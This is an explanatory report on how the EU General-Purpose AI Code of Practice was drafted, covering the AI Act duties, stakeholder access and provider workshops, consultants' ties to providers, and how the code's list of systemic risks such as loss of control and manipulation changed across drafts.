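# Who shapes AI safety codes: what multi-stakeholder drafting kept, weakened and dropped

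## What is an AI safety code, and why are outsiders asked to help write it?

An AI safety code is a written set of commitments about what developers of powerful AI models will do to find, reduce and report the dangers those models create. A developer might promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to tell a public authority about serious accidents. Several such codes exist. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code) has an unusually full public record because the European Commission published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025.

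The EU code covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Under EU law, a provider is a company or body that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider that formally agrees to follow the code is a signatory.

Unlike a law, which binds everyone within its scope, a code binds only those who sign it. A company's own safety policy may contain much the same promises as a code, but the company writes it alone and can change it at short notice. Technical standards are more like codes. The important kind in the EU is the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Most of the writers are industry experts, with a smaller share from civil society and trade unions, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*,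 an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Standards bodies work by consensus and are slow.

Codes also differ in whether they are backed by law. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European think tank interface, compares the EU code with the principles that the G7 governments agreed in their Hiroshima Process and the safety commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul. Those principles and commitments are entirely voluntary. Signing the EU code is voluntary too, but the duties it covers are legally binding. A provider of a top-tier model must evaluate that model whether or not it signs, and the code sets out in detail what a proper evaluation involves.

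### What the AI Act requires

Those duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to add rules for a technology that was changing while they debated it. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to untested legal requirements for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The final deal, which negotiators worked out in private, included codes of practice. The idea of a code thus seems to have started as a lighter alternative to regulation, but the EU ended up with both binding duties in broad language and a code to fill in the detail.

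The duties for every provider are in *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
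- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

*Article 55*, as reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for the provider of a model that poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. What these duties require in practice depends largely on how words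 like "adequate" are defined, so it matters who defines them.

"Systemic risk" is one of those terms. The European Commission describes it in plain language as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, in Article 3(65), is more detailed. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

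The Act's wording on systemic risk can support either a long list of risks or a short one. Someone worried about discrimination can point to "fundamental rights". An opponent can reply that much simpler software discriminates too, so the risk is hardly specific to the most capable models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes the uncertainty about systemic risk into law, as a flexible and uncertain category, rather than resolving it. That seems right, and it left the EU code's drafters a good deal of discretion.

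Under *Article 51*, again in the European Commission's version, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

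The threshold is outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act's text of July 2026 still has the old figure, while the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". This matters for the EU code because the first draft openly assumed that there would be few such models and providers, and its drafters warned that the text might need significant changes if that proved wrong.

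### What a signatory gets

Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing the code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* says signatories get "a presumption of compliance with the AI Act", while Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says there is no presumption of conformity. With a presumption, the authority starts by assuming the company complies and has to show otherwise. Without one, the company offers its adherence to the code as evidence, which the authority weighs case by case.

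The Act's wording shows that Technology's Legal Edge is right. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence attaches "the presumption of conformity" only to harmonised standards. Article 55(2) repeats the rule for models with systemic risk. When the EU code appeared, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed, and the Commission had not requested one.

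In late 2024, CSIS pointed out that the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, and expected this to work much like a presumption even though the law could not call it one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, removed that power by replacing the paragraph that contained it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. Article 53 still mentions "an approved code of practice", although Article 56 no longer has an approval procedure. The sensible reading is that an approved code is one that has passed the Commission's assessment. The EU code passed the assessment on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply.

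Signatories get an easier relationship with their supervisor. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that enforcement for them will focus on whether they follow the code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". A provider that does not sign must show compliance another way, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

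This benefit is real but limited, and a provider that can walk away has a strong negotiating position. But providers had something to lose if the drafting failed. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules that bound everyone.

### Why bring in outsiders?

The EU code is a form of co-regulation, in which a law sets the aims and the regulated companies and others help to write the detail. Under pure self-regulation, companies would choose the aims as well. According to CSIS, lawmakers did not order a standard instead because the rules were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, much too soon for the standards bodies. CSIS also says that AI safety was a young field, that only a few companies had the necessary expertise, and that sound risk management was not yet common practice even among them.

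Multi-stakeholder drafting also involves people who are neither regulators nor regulated, such as civil society groups, academics, copyright holders and firms that build on other companies' models. Co-regulation doesn't have to include them. For instance, the companies concerned or their trade associations write the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law.

The usual arguments for involving outsiders concern expertise, legitimacy and willingness to comply. Companies hold much of the knowledge of how these models behave, and a fairly small number of outside researchers hold much of the rest, so officials on their own would write tests that do not work. The rules also affect people who have no say in a provider's decisions, and those people have a better reason to accept a text if someone represented them while it could still be changed. Finally, the hope is that companies will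 follow rules more readily if they helped write them, which is especially important for a voluntary code because it achieves very little if companies don't sign it.

The standard worry is capture, where rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve it. Companies have the most knowledge, the most money at stake and enough staff to answer every consultation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that wide discretion for providers and industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. In March 2025, while the EU code was still in draft, *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) described a debate already overshadowed by conflicting interests and growing political pressure.

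The reasons for involving companies are also reasons to fear capture, because drafters who need a company's knowledge and signature have to listen to it. But a company can be heard without getting what it wants, so a list of participants is weak evidence of capture, and changes in the text are better evidence.

The Act gives no one a right to take part in drafting a code. Under *Article 56*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office "may invite" providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society, industry, academia and other interested parties have a weaker role: they "may support the process". *Recital 116*, an explanatory note to the Act on the European Commission's site, is more tentative still, saying the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and experts. The phrase "involvement of all interested parties", which MediaLaws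 attributes to Article 56, does not appear in the article. The closest provision requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that take "due account" of everyone's needs and interests, including those of affected people. That is a goal for the finished text, and officials could in principle pursue it without inviting anyone.

### How the drafting opened up

According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards "a process behind closed doors" but changed course after substantial public and political pressure. CSIS does not name the people who applied that pressure. The AI Office then ran a much more open process, appointing 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code and letting about 1,000 participants comment on it.

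The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave April 2025 as the expected completion date for the Code. The deadline in the AI Act was 2 May.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens a public consultation and calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
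| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four separate documents |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The drafting schedule was tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to produce the second. The longest gap was the four months between the third draft and the final text.

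The final version has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as "separately authored". The Transparency chapter includes a standard form that providers can use to document their models. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. The Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk and is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Other providers can sign just the first two chapters.

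## Who took part in drafting the EU code, and what could each group do?

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes the plan for the drafting. People and organisations had until 25 August 2024 to apply, and different types of applicants had to prove different things.

A provider had to operate in the EU or show real steps towards doing so. Trade associations and downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models, had to meet a similar test and also show a legitimate interest. Academics and other independent experts could live anywhere but needed expertise in at least one of the topics, and they took part as individuals, not on behalf of their universities. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations, which represent copyright owners such as authors and publishers, needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that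 they represented the people they claimed to speak for. The AI Office advised organisations that spoke only for themselves to take part through a larger one.

A start-up could join on its own, but a small charity might have to join through an umbrella group. Participants were unpaid, though all the meetings were online, which saved on travel costs.

### How a round of drafting worked

All the participants together made up the plenary. Each of them could join one or more of its four working groups:

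- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, including the list of risks, for which the AI Office supplied a first proposal;
- reducing those risks, including through cybersecurity;
- risk management inside the companies, including the reporting of serious incidents.

Three of the four groups therefore worked on duties that apply only to the most capable models.

The chairs wrote the code, and participants commented on it. Under the call, participants were to look for common ground, but they had no vote, and the chairs did not have to explain why they had rejected a suggestion. The final text was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly, which left a great deal to the judgement of the 13 people writing it.

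The AI Office chose those 13 from volunteers, who had to have relevant expertise and no financial or other interest that could affect their independence. Most were academics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, chaired the group on reducing systemic risks. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the one on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert co-chaired the remaining group. Some of the vice-chairs came from research organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI, but none came from a consumer or children's rights group.

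The chairs started with almost 430 submissions from a public consultation, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). After the first draft appeared in November, the working groups met online, where participants could speak, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in live polls, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft.

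Later rounds seem to have drawn fewer responses. The Commission's files hold about 229 general feedback forms on the second draft and 158 on the third. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 354 for the first draft, because the risk-assessment group had its own form from the second draft onwards. Responses on that form also fell, from about 150 to 107, so both counts dropped by roughly 30% between the second draft and the third. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft, against almost four weeks for the second, though those weeks included Christmas. Some may also have lost patience.

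Members of the governance and copyright groups had to submit written comments on the second draft before they could discuss it with the chairs. Everyone's comments were due by 15 January 2025, but the governance group met on the 16th and the copyright group on the 17th. The providers' own workshops followed in the week of 20 January.

National governments took part separately, through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the board's steering group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024 and outlined their work to the full board on 10 December. The next day they met the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act. Public bodies from other countries could attend the plenary as observers if they worked on AI risk.

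### What the groups wanted

CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written after the second draft, divides the participants into factions and puts three groups under civil society. The safety organisations, which CSIS calls "effective altruists or long-termists", worried about extreme and even existential risks and wanted strict measures for the most capable models. Consumer and human rights organisations cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the near term. Rightsholders wanted to know what providers had trained their models on so they could enforce their copyright.

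These groups all wanted a stricter code, but in different areas, so a safety organisation could have won everything it asked for without children's groups or news agencies gaining anything. Rights and children's organisations protested in a joint letter to the Commission (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025) that the third draft made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. EANA, the European alliance of news agencies, wanted a clear obligation on providers to publish their copyright policies, and stronger measures to keep providers away from pirate sites. It also objected to the code's reliance on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone.

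Industry was also divided. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), so a smaller provider would have had far fewer commitments to meet than Google or OpenAI. Open-source developers overlapped with the other industry groups but had a particular interest in the AI Act's exemptions for open models.

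Downstream firms, many of them small, depended on model providers for information but had reason to oppose them over any attempt to pass responsibility downstream. CSIS criticised one such measure in the second draft. The measure would have required providers to ensure that downstream firms evaluated models as rigorously as the providers did.

The academics took part as individuals and had no common position. Governments' positions are harder to determine because they discussed the drafts with the chairs in separate meetings.

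### How many people, and from where?

The usual figure of 1,000 participants includes both organisations and individuals. Before the opening plenary, the European Commission announced that the call had attracted almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals worldwide", so a multinational company and a single professor each counted once. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. If both figures are right, about 600 participants were individuals.

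The published figures for industry's share of participants conflict, probably because CSIS counted everyone who took part and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) counted only organisations. CSIS put industry at roughly 20%. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* put it at nearly half, with civil society at only 11%. Neither organisation gives a source or says what total its percentages are based on, but 20% of 1,000 participants is 200, and nearly half of 400 organisations is a little under 200. If EPD did count only organisations, only about 44 of them were from civil society.

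The two also seem to define civil society differently, since CSIS includes rightsholders. CEPIC (2024), which represents picture agencies, reported that rightsholders made up a quarter of the 427 respondents to the consultation held before drafting began. That breakdown is more precise than the others, but it describes the consultation, which was open to people who never joined the plenary.

| Source | What it probably counts | Result |
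|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Organisations and individuals who answered the call | Almost 1,000 |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Organisations only | Nearly 400 |
| CSIS | All participants | Industry about 20% |
| EPD | Organisations only | Industry nearly half, civil society 11% |
| CEPIC | Respondents to the earlier consultation | Industry 32%, rightsholders 25%, civil society 16%, academia 13% |

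Since nobody voted, none of these shares says much about influence. Access to the chairs is a better place to look.

### The provider workshops

Providers could do everything the other participants could, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes providers as the main addressees of the code and calls the workshops "crucial" because they allowed direct discussion with the chairs. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all plenary participants high-level minutes. By late March 2025, the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had reached the "fourth provider workshops".

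*Coded for Privileged Access* is the most detailed account of how this worked in practice. It is an investigation by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Their researchers interviewed insiders, several of whom stayed anonymous, and analysed lobby papers. These included confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU governments, in which both companies used identical wording on whether providers should have to assess discrimination.

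The investigators found 15 US companies on the reported list of firms invited to the provider workshops. These were nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 firms. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources said the promised minutes never reached them. The Commission does hold minutes of five workshops, so the complaint is presumably about who received them.

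The ordinary meetings gave most participants little chance to talk. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, only react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline fell before they received the document they wanted to speak about. This is compatible with the Commission's description of spoken feedback and live polls, since a few people did speak and the rest could vote.

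Participants also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. This was a handicap for small organisations, which need allies more than large companies such as Google do.

According to the investigation, the third draft was nearly a month late and arrived without notice. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after that draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them "only minor changes" were still possible.

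Corporate Europe Observatory is not a neutral source. It had campaigned against Big Tech's influence on the AI Act before the drafting began, and most of the participants it quotes belonged to groups that disliked the third draft. It quotes no interviews with chairs or providers' employees. It did ask the Commission and the AI Office for comment, but had received no reply when it published. Some apparent support for its investigation is not independent. For instance, the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorses the findings, but the council was one of the investigation's sources.

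Even so, the Commission's own pages confirm several of the main facts about access. They show that providers had repeated workshops, that the third draft was delayed from the week of 17 February to 11 March, and that a plan to invite civil society groups and downstream firms to workshops appeared only with that draft. Only the investigators' sources support the claim about missing minutes and the account of what the organisers said at the civil society workshop.

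The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The statement about channels is hard to reconcile with the workshops the Commission itself had announced for providers. But the investigation's larger claim, that privileged access led to a weaker code, depends on what changed in the text and whether the companies would have got those changes without that access.

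### The case for talking to providers directly

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By headcount Google was right, since there were only about 30 developers among nearly 400 organisations and several hundred individuals. CSIS shared the concern and warned that a code drafted "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

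The drafters needed providers' knowledge and signatures, but direct talks also had a practical purpose. Providers may be unwilling to discuss security weaknesses or unreleased models in front of a thousand people, some of whom work for competitors. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

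These are good reasons to hold provider workshops, but they don't explain why other participants went without high-level minutes, or why civil society had to wait until the third draft for its own workshop.

Equal access to meetings would not have given the groups equal influence. Civil society organisations often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some of those who praised the process as inclusive still found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier. Large companies could also work outside the process, through private meetings with the Commission and papers to the governments that sit on the AI Board. They had a powerful ally in the US government, whose mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Civil society organisations wrote letters too,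 but unlike the companies, they could not threaten to refuse to sign the code.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to providers:

- Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the code. It also had partnerships with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
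- Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which calls itself "a key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The AI Office's call described the contractor's work as logistical and administrative, but its examples included "consolidating inputs". Insiders told the investigators that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for use in the drafting. Someone who summarises hundreds of submissions partly decides which points the chairs notice. There is no evidence that anyone slanted a summary. Checking for this would mean comparing the summaries with the original submissions.

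Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Demmke thought the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone declined to say what tasks the consortium had carried out, and the other two did not respond.

In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They pointed to the Commission's own tender documents, which barred contractors with conflicting interests that could affect their work. They could also cite a 2020 case, described in Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, in which the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said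 the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

The outcome of the complaint is unclear. It is not among the key inquiries described in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, or among the three ongoing AI inquiries that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of those three does concern a code of practice, but it is about possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, such as the reporting of energy consumption.

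### The closed final stage

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, more than three months before the final text appeared. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, during those months, the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. If that is true, those companies could react to specific wording that hardly anyone else had seen, while the chairs were still settling it.

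The allegation of privileged access is plausible but unproven. The article is an opinion piece and does not say which companies saw the text, but Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior Commission post that year and may have been well placed to know. Gardhouse and colleagues mention the same concern, but Amin Oueslati is one of those colleagues, so this is not separate confirmation. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, also complains in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* of a closed-door process with industry during the drafting.

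Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting on 2 April 2025. It objected to "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and to the tech industry's "overwhelming influence", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Others considered leaving but stayed. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying they let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further without them. The drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders left, whereas a provider's withdrawal would have threatened the whole project.

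### Did any rules apply?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that an EU regulation governs how standards bodies develop harmonised standards, while the code's drafters had only the vague wording of Article 56 to go on. In his view, the process had "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards", and many of the academics leading it had no legal expertise or experience of standard-setting. He thought this was both unwise and unlawful. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and Ebers expected it to treat the code the same way, so the drafting would have to meet rule-of-law requirements.

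Two assumptions weaken the legal part of this argument. Ebers expected signatories to get a presumption of conformity, but they do not. He also expected the Commission to formally approve the code, but it has since lost that power. Some of his description is too harsh as well. The AI Office published every draft, and the chairs reported to the AI Board and the Parliament, although reporting to these bodies did not in itself make the chairs accountable to them.

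His basic point about procedure is sound, however. The AI Office's call set out a plan without giving participants any rights. When a draft came late or minutes failed to arrive, they could complain, but they had no specific rule to enforce. A minimum comment period, or a duty to publish contacts with providers, would have given them one.

Formal rules don't guarantee openness, though. In 2025 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in harmonised standards for AI. The civil society organisation whose complaint led to the inquiry objected that the two European standards bodies in charge don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings.

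## Which risks must providers assess, and how did that list change?

The EU code lists systemic risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess. For each one, the signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. For a risk that is not on the list, the signatory first decides whether it is systemic. Whether a risk is listed therefore matters a lot, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes the choice of risks as one of the most contentious topics in the drafting.

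The list of risks shrank from six in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to five in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and four in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept those four. The table shows each risk's place on the list and the key words of its definition.

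| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1st: "offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation" | 1st: "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | 1st: "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | 3rd: "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" |
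| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2nd: enabling "weapons attacks" | 2nd: enabling "weapons attacks" | 2nd: enabling "attacks or accidents" | 1st: enabling "attacks or accidents" |
| Loss of control | 3rd: "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | 5th, as "Loss of human oversight": "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI" | 4th: "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models | 2nd: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
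| Automated AI research | 4th: "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" | Part of loss of human oversight: "could greatly accelerate AI research and development" | Part of loss of control: "autonomous AI research and development" | Part of loss of control: "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" |
| Manipulation | 5th: "large-scale persuasion and manipulation, as well as large-scale disinformation or misinformation" | 3rd: "large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" | 3rd: "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" | 4th: "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |
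| Discrimination | 6th: "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | 4th: "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" | Off the list; "risk to non-discrimination" is a risk "for potential consideration" | Off the list; "non-discrimination" is an example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Duty to look for other risks | Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" | Signatories "commit to considering" a second list | Signatories "shall additionally select" other risks that meet two conditions | Signatories must compile a list of possible risks and analyse it |

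In the final text, loss of control moved from last to second on the list of risks. The order has no legal effect and the chairs did not explain it, so the move may mean nothing.

### The four risks that stayed

The definition of cyber offence narrowed after the first draft, which covered offensive capabilities in general. Under that draft, a model that helped a beginner find an ordinary software flaw might have counted. From the second draft onwards, the definition focused on large-scale and sophisticated attacks. The final text adds that this includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers.

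The third draft expanded the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category to include accidents. The final text then raised the threshold slightly. A model must now significantly increase the potential impact of an attack, whereas in the third draft any increase was enough.

The chairs' only explanation for these changes was that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions in the third draft. The risk appendix in the final text has no note on changes.

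The manipulation category changed more. The first draft covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, argued in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on that draft, that manipulation depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce it meaningfully by looking at a model alone. The chairs kept the category, but the second draft no longer mentioned disinformation by name and focused on risks such as election interference and coordinated campaigns.

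The third draft's definition of manipulation did not mention elections or democracy. Instead, "risk to democratic processes" and "false content" were on the optional list. Disinformation had thus been treated much as discrimination had, but with far less attention. However, the draft also included a strict guideline that providers should assume a risk of harmful manipulation unless they could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that their model would enable the manipulative techniques that the AI Act bans.

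The final text drops that test and restores a mention of democratic processes, as something manipulation could undermine. It also adds a tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information" to the possible causes of systemic risk. This partly addresses the concern of Reporters Without Borders, which left the drafting in April over the right to information. There is no evidence that its departure led to the change.

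Loss of control is the only risk whose name the chairs changed and later restored. In the second draft, they called it "loss of human oversight" without giving a reason. In the third, they restored the original name "following stakeholder feedback that the original label was clearer", but did not say which stakeholders. The definition also improved. Hugging Face had complained in 2024 that loss of control was "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". The final definition is at least clear, since one can ask whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a particular model. It also no longer requires the loss of control to threaten public safety or cause another systemic risk.

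### Where automated AI research went

The first draft listed automated AI research as a systemic risk in its own right. This means using AI models to do the work of AI researchers, such as designing and running experiments or training new models. The worry is that it could speed up progress so much that dangerous models appear before anyone has worked out how to make them safe.

It lost that status five weeks later, in the second draft. The chairs instead made it one of the examples under loss of human oversight and added it to a list of model capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. In the code, a source is something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with other things.

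The chairs did not mention automated AI research when they explained the second draft's changes. They said they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves", though signatories should consider them when analysing risks. Hugging Face had argued something very similar about automated AI research, which it called "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at best a factor in other risks. The chairs may have got the idea from Hugging Face, from someone else who made the same point, or from their own discussions.

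Both traces remain in the final text. Loss of control may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", and the list of risk sources includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development".

So the final code still covers automated AI research, but more narrowly. In the first draft, faster AI development was itself the danger. In the third, the danger was the "unpredictable emergence" of new models without adequate safeguards. In the final text, the mandatory list covers automated research only if it could lead to people losing control of a model. A company might keep full control of its models but use them to advance so quickly that neither regulators nor its own safety staff can keep up. The first draft clearly covered this risk. Under the final text, a signatory would have to identify it as a further systemic risk, perhaps under "concentration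 of power", one of the code's examples of risks to look for.

Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, but they no longer have to develop separate ones for automated AI research. Treating a capability as a cause instead of a harm is reasonable, but it lets a provider give that capability much less attention.

### Hugging Face's objection to the remaining risks

Most critics of the third draft wanted a longer mandatory list, but Hugging Face wanted a shorter one. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment made two days after the draft appeared, it accepted only one of the four risks, cyber offence. It called this risk "by far the most concrete" because plausible scenarios could guide measurement and mitigation. It asked the chairs to move the other three to the optional list, at least until a review in two years' time.

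Its reasons differed from risk to risk:

- On biological weapons, it cited a study which found that the models of the day posed no immediate risk and that more work was needed on how future models might.
- On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in misinformation on online platforms. It also objected that developers would decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant.
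- On loss of control, it thought the idea was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

The underlying concern was about small and open developers. Without an agreed scientific method for assessing a risk, nobody can prove they have assessed it properly. A large company can still spend money on tests that look relevant, but a small developer that relies on shared, public research has none to use.

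Hugging Face had made a related complaint about the first draft. It thought the list followed the safety policies the largest developers had already published, because the drafters could expect those companies to agree to it. It wanted more attention to harms from careless deployment at huge scale, such as faulty AI-generated code that brings down essential services, or chatbots that collect personal data others can exploit.

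The point about measurement is sound and applies to all four risks to some degree, but it does not justify making the three risks optional. The chairs were writing for models that companies would release in 2025 and later, so a study of existing models could not settle the matter. The drafts also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. And if the science is immature, requiring providers to assess a risk may get the research done.

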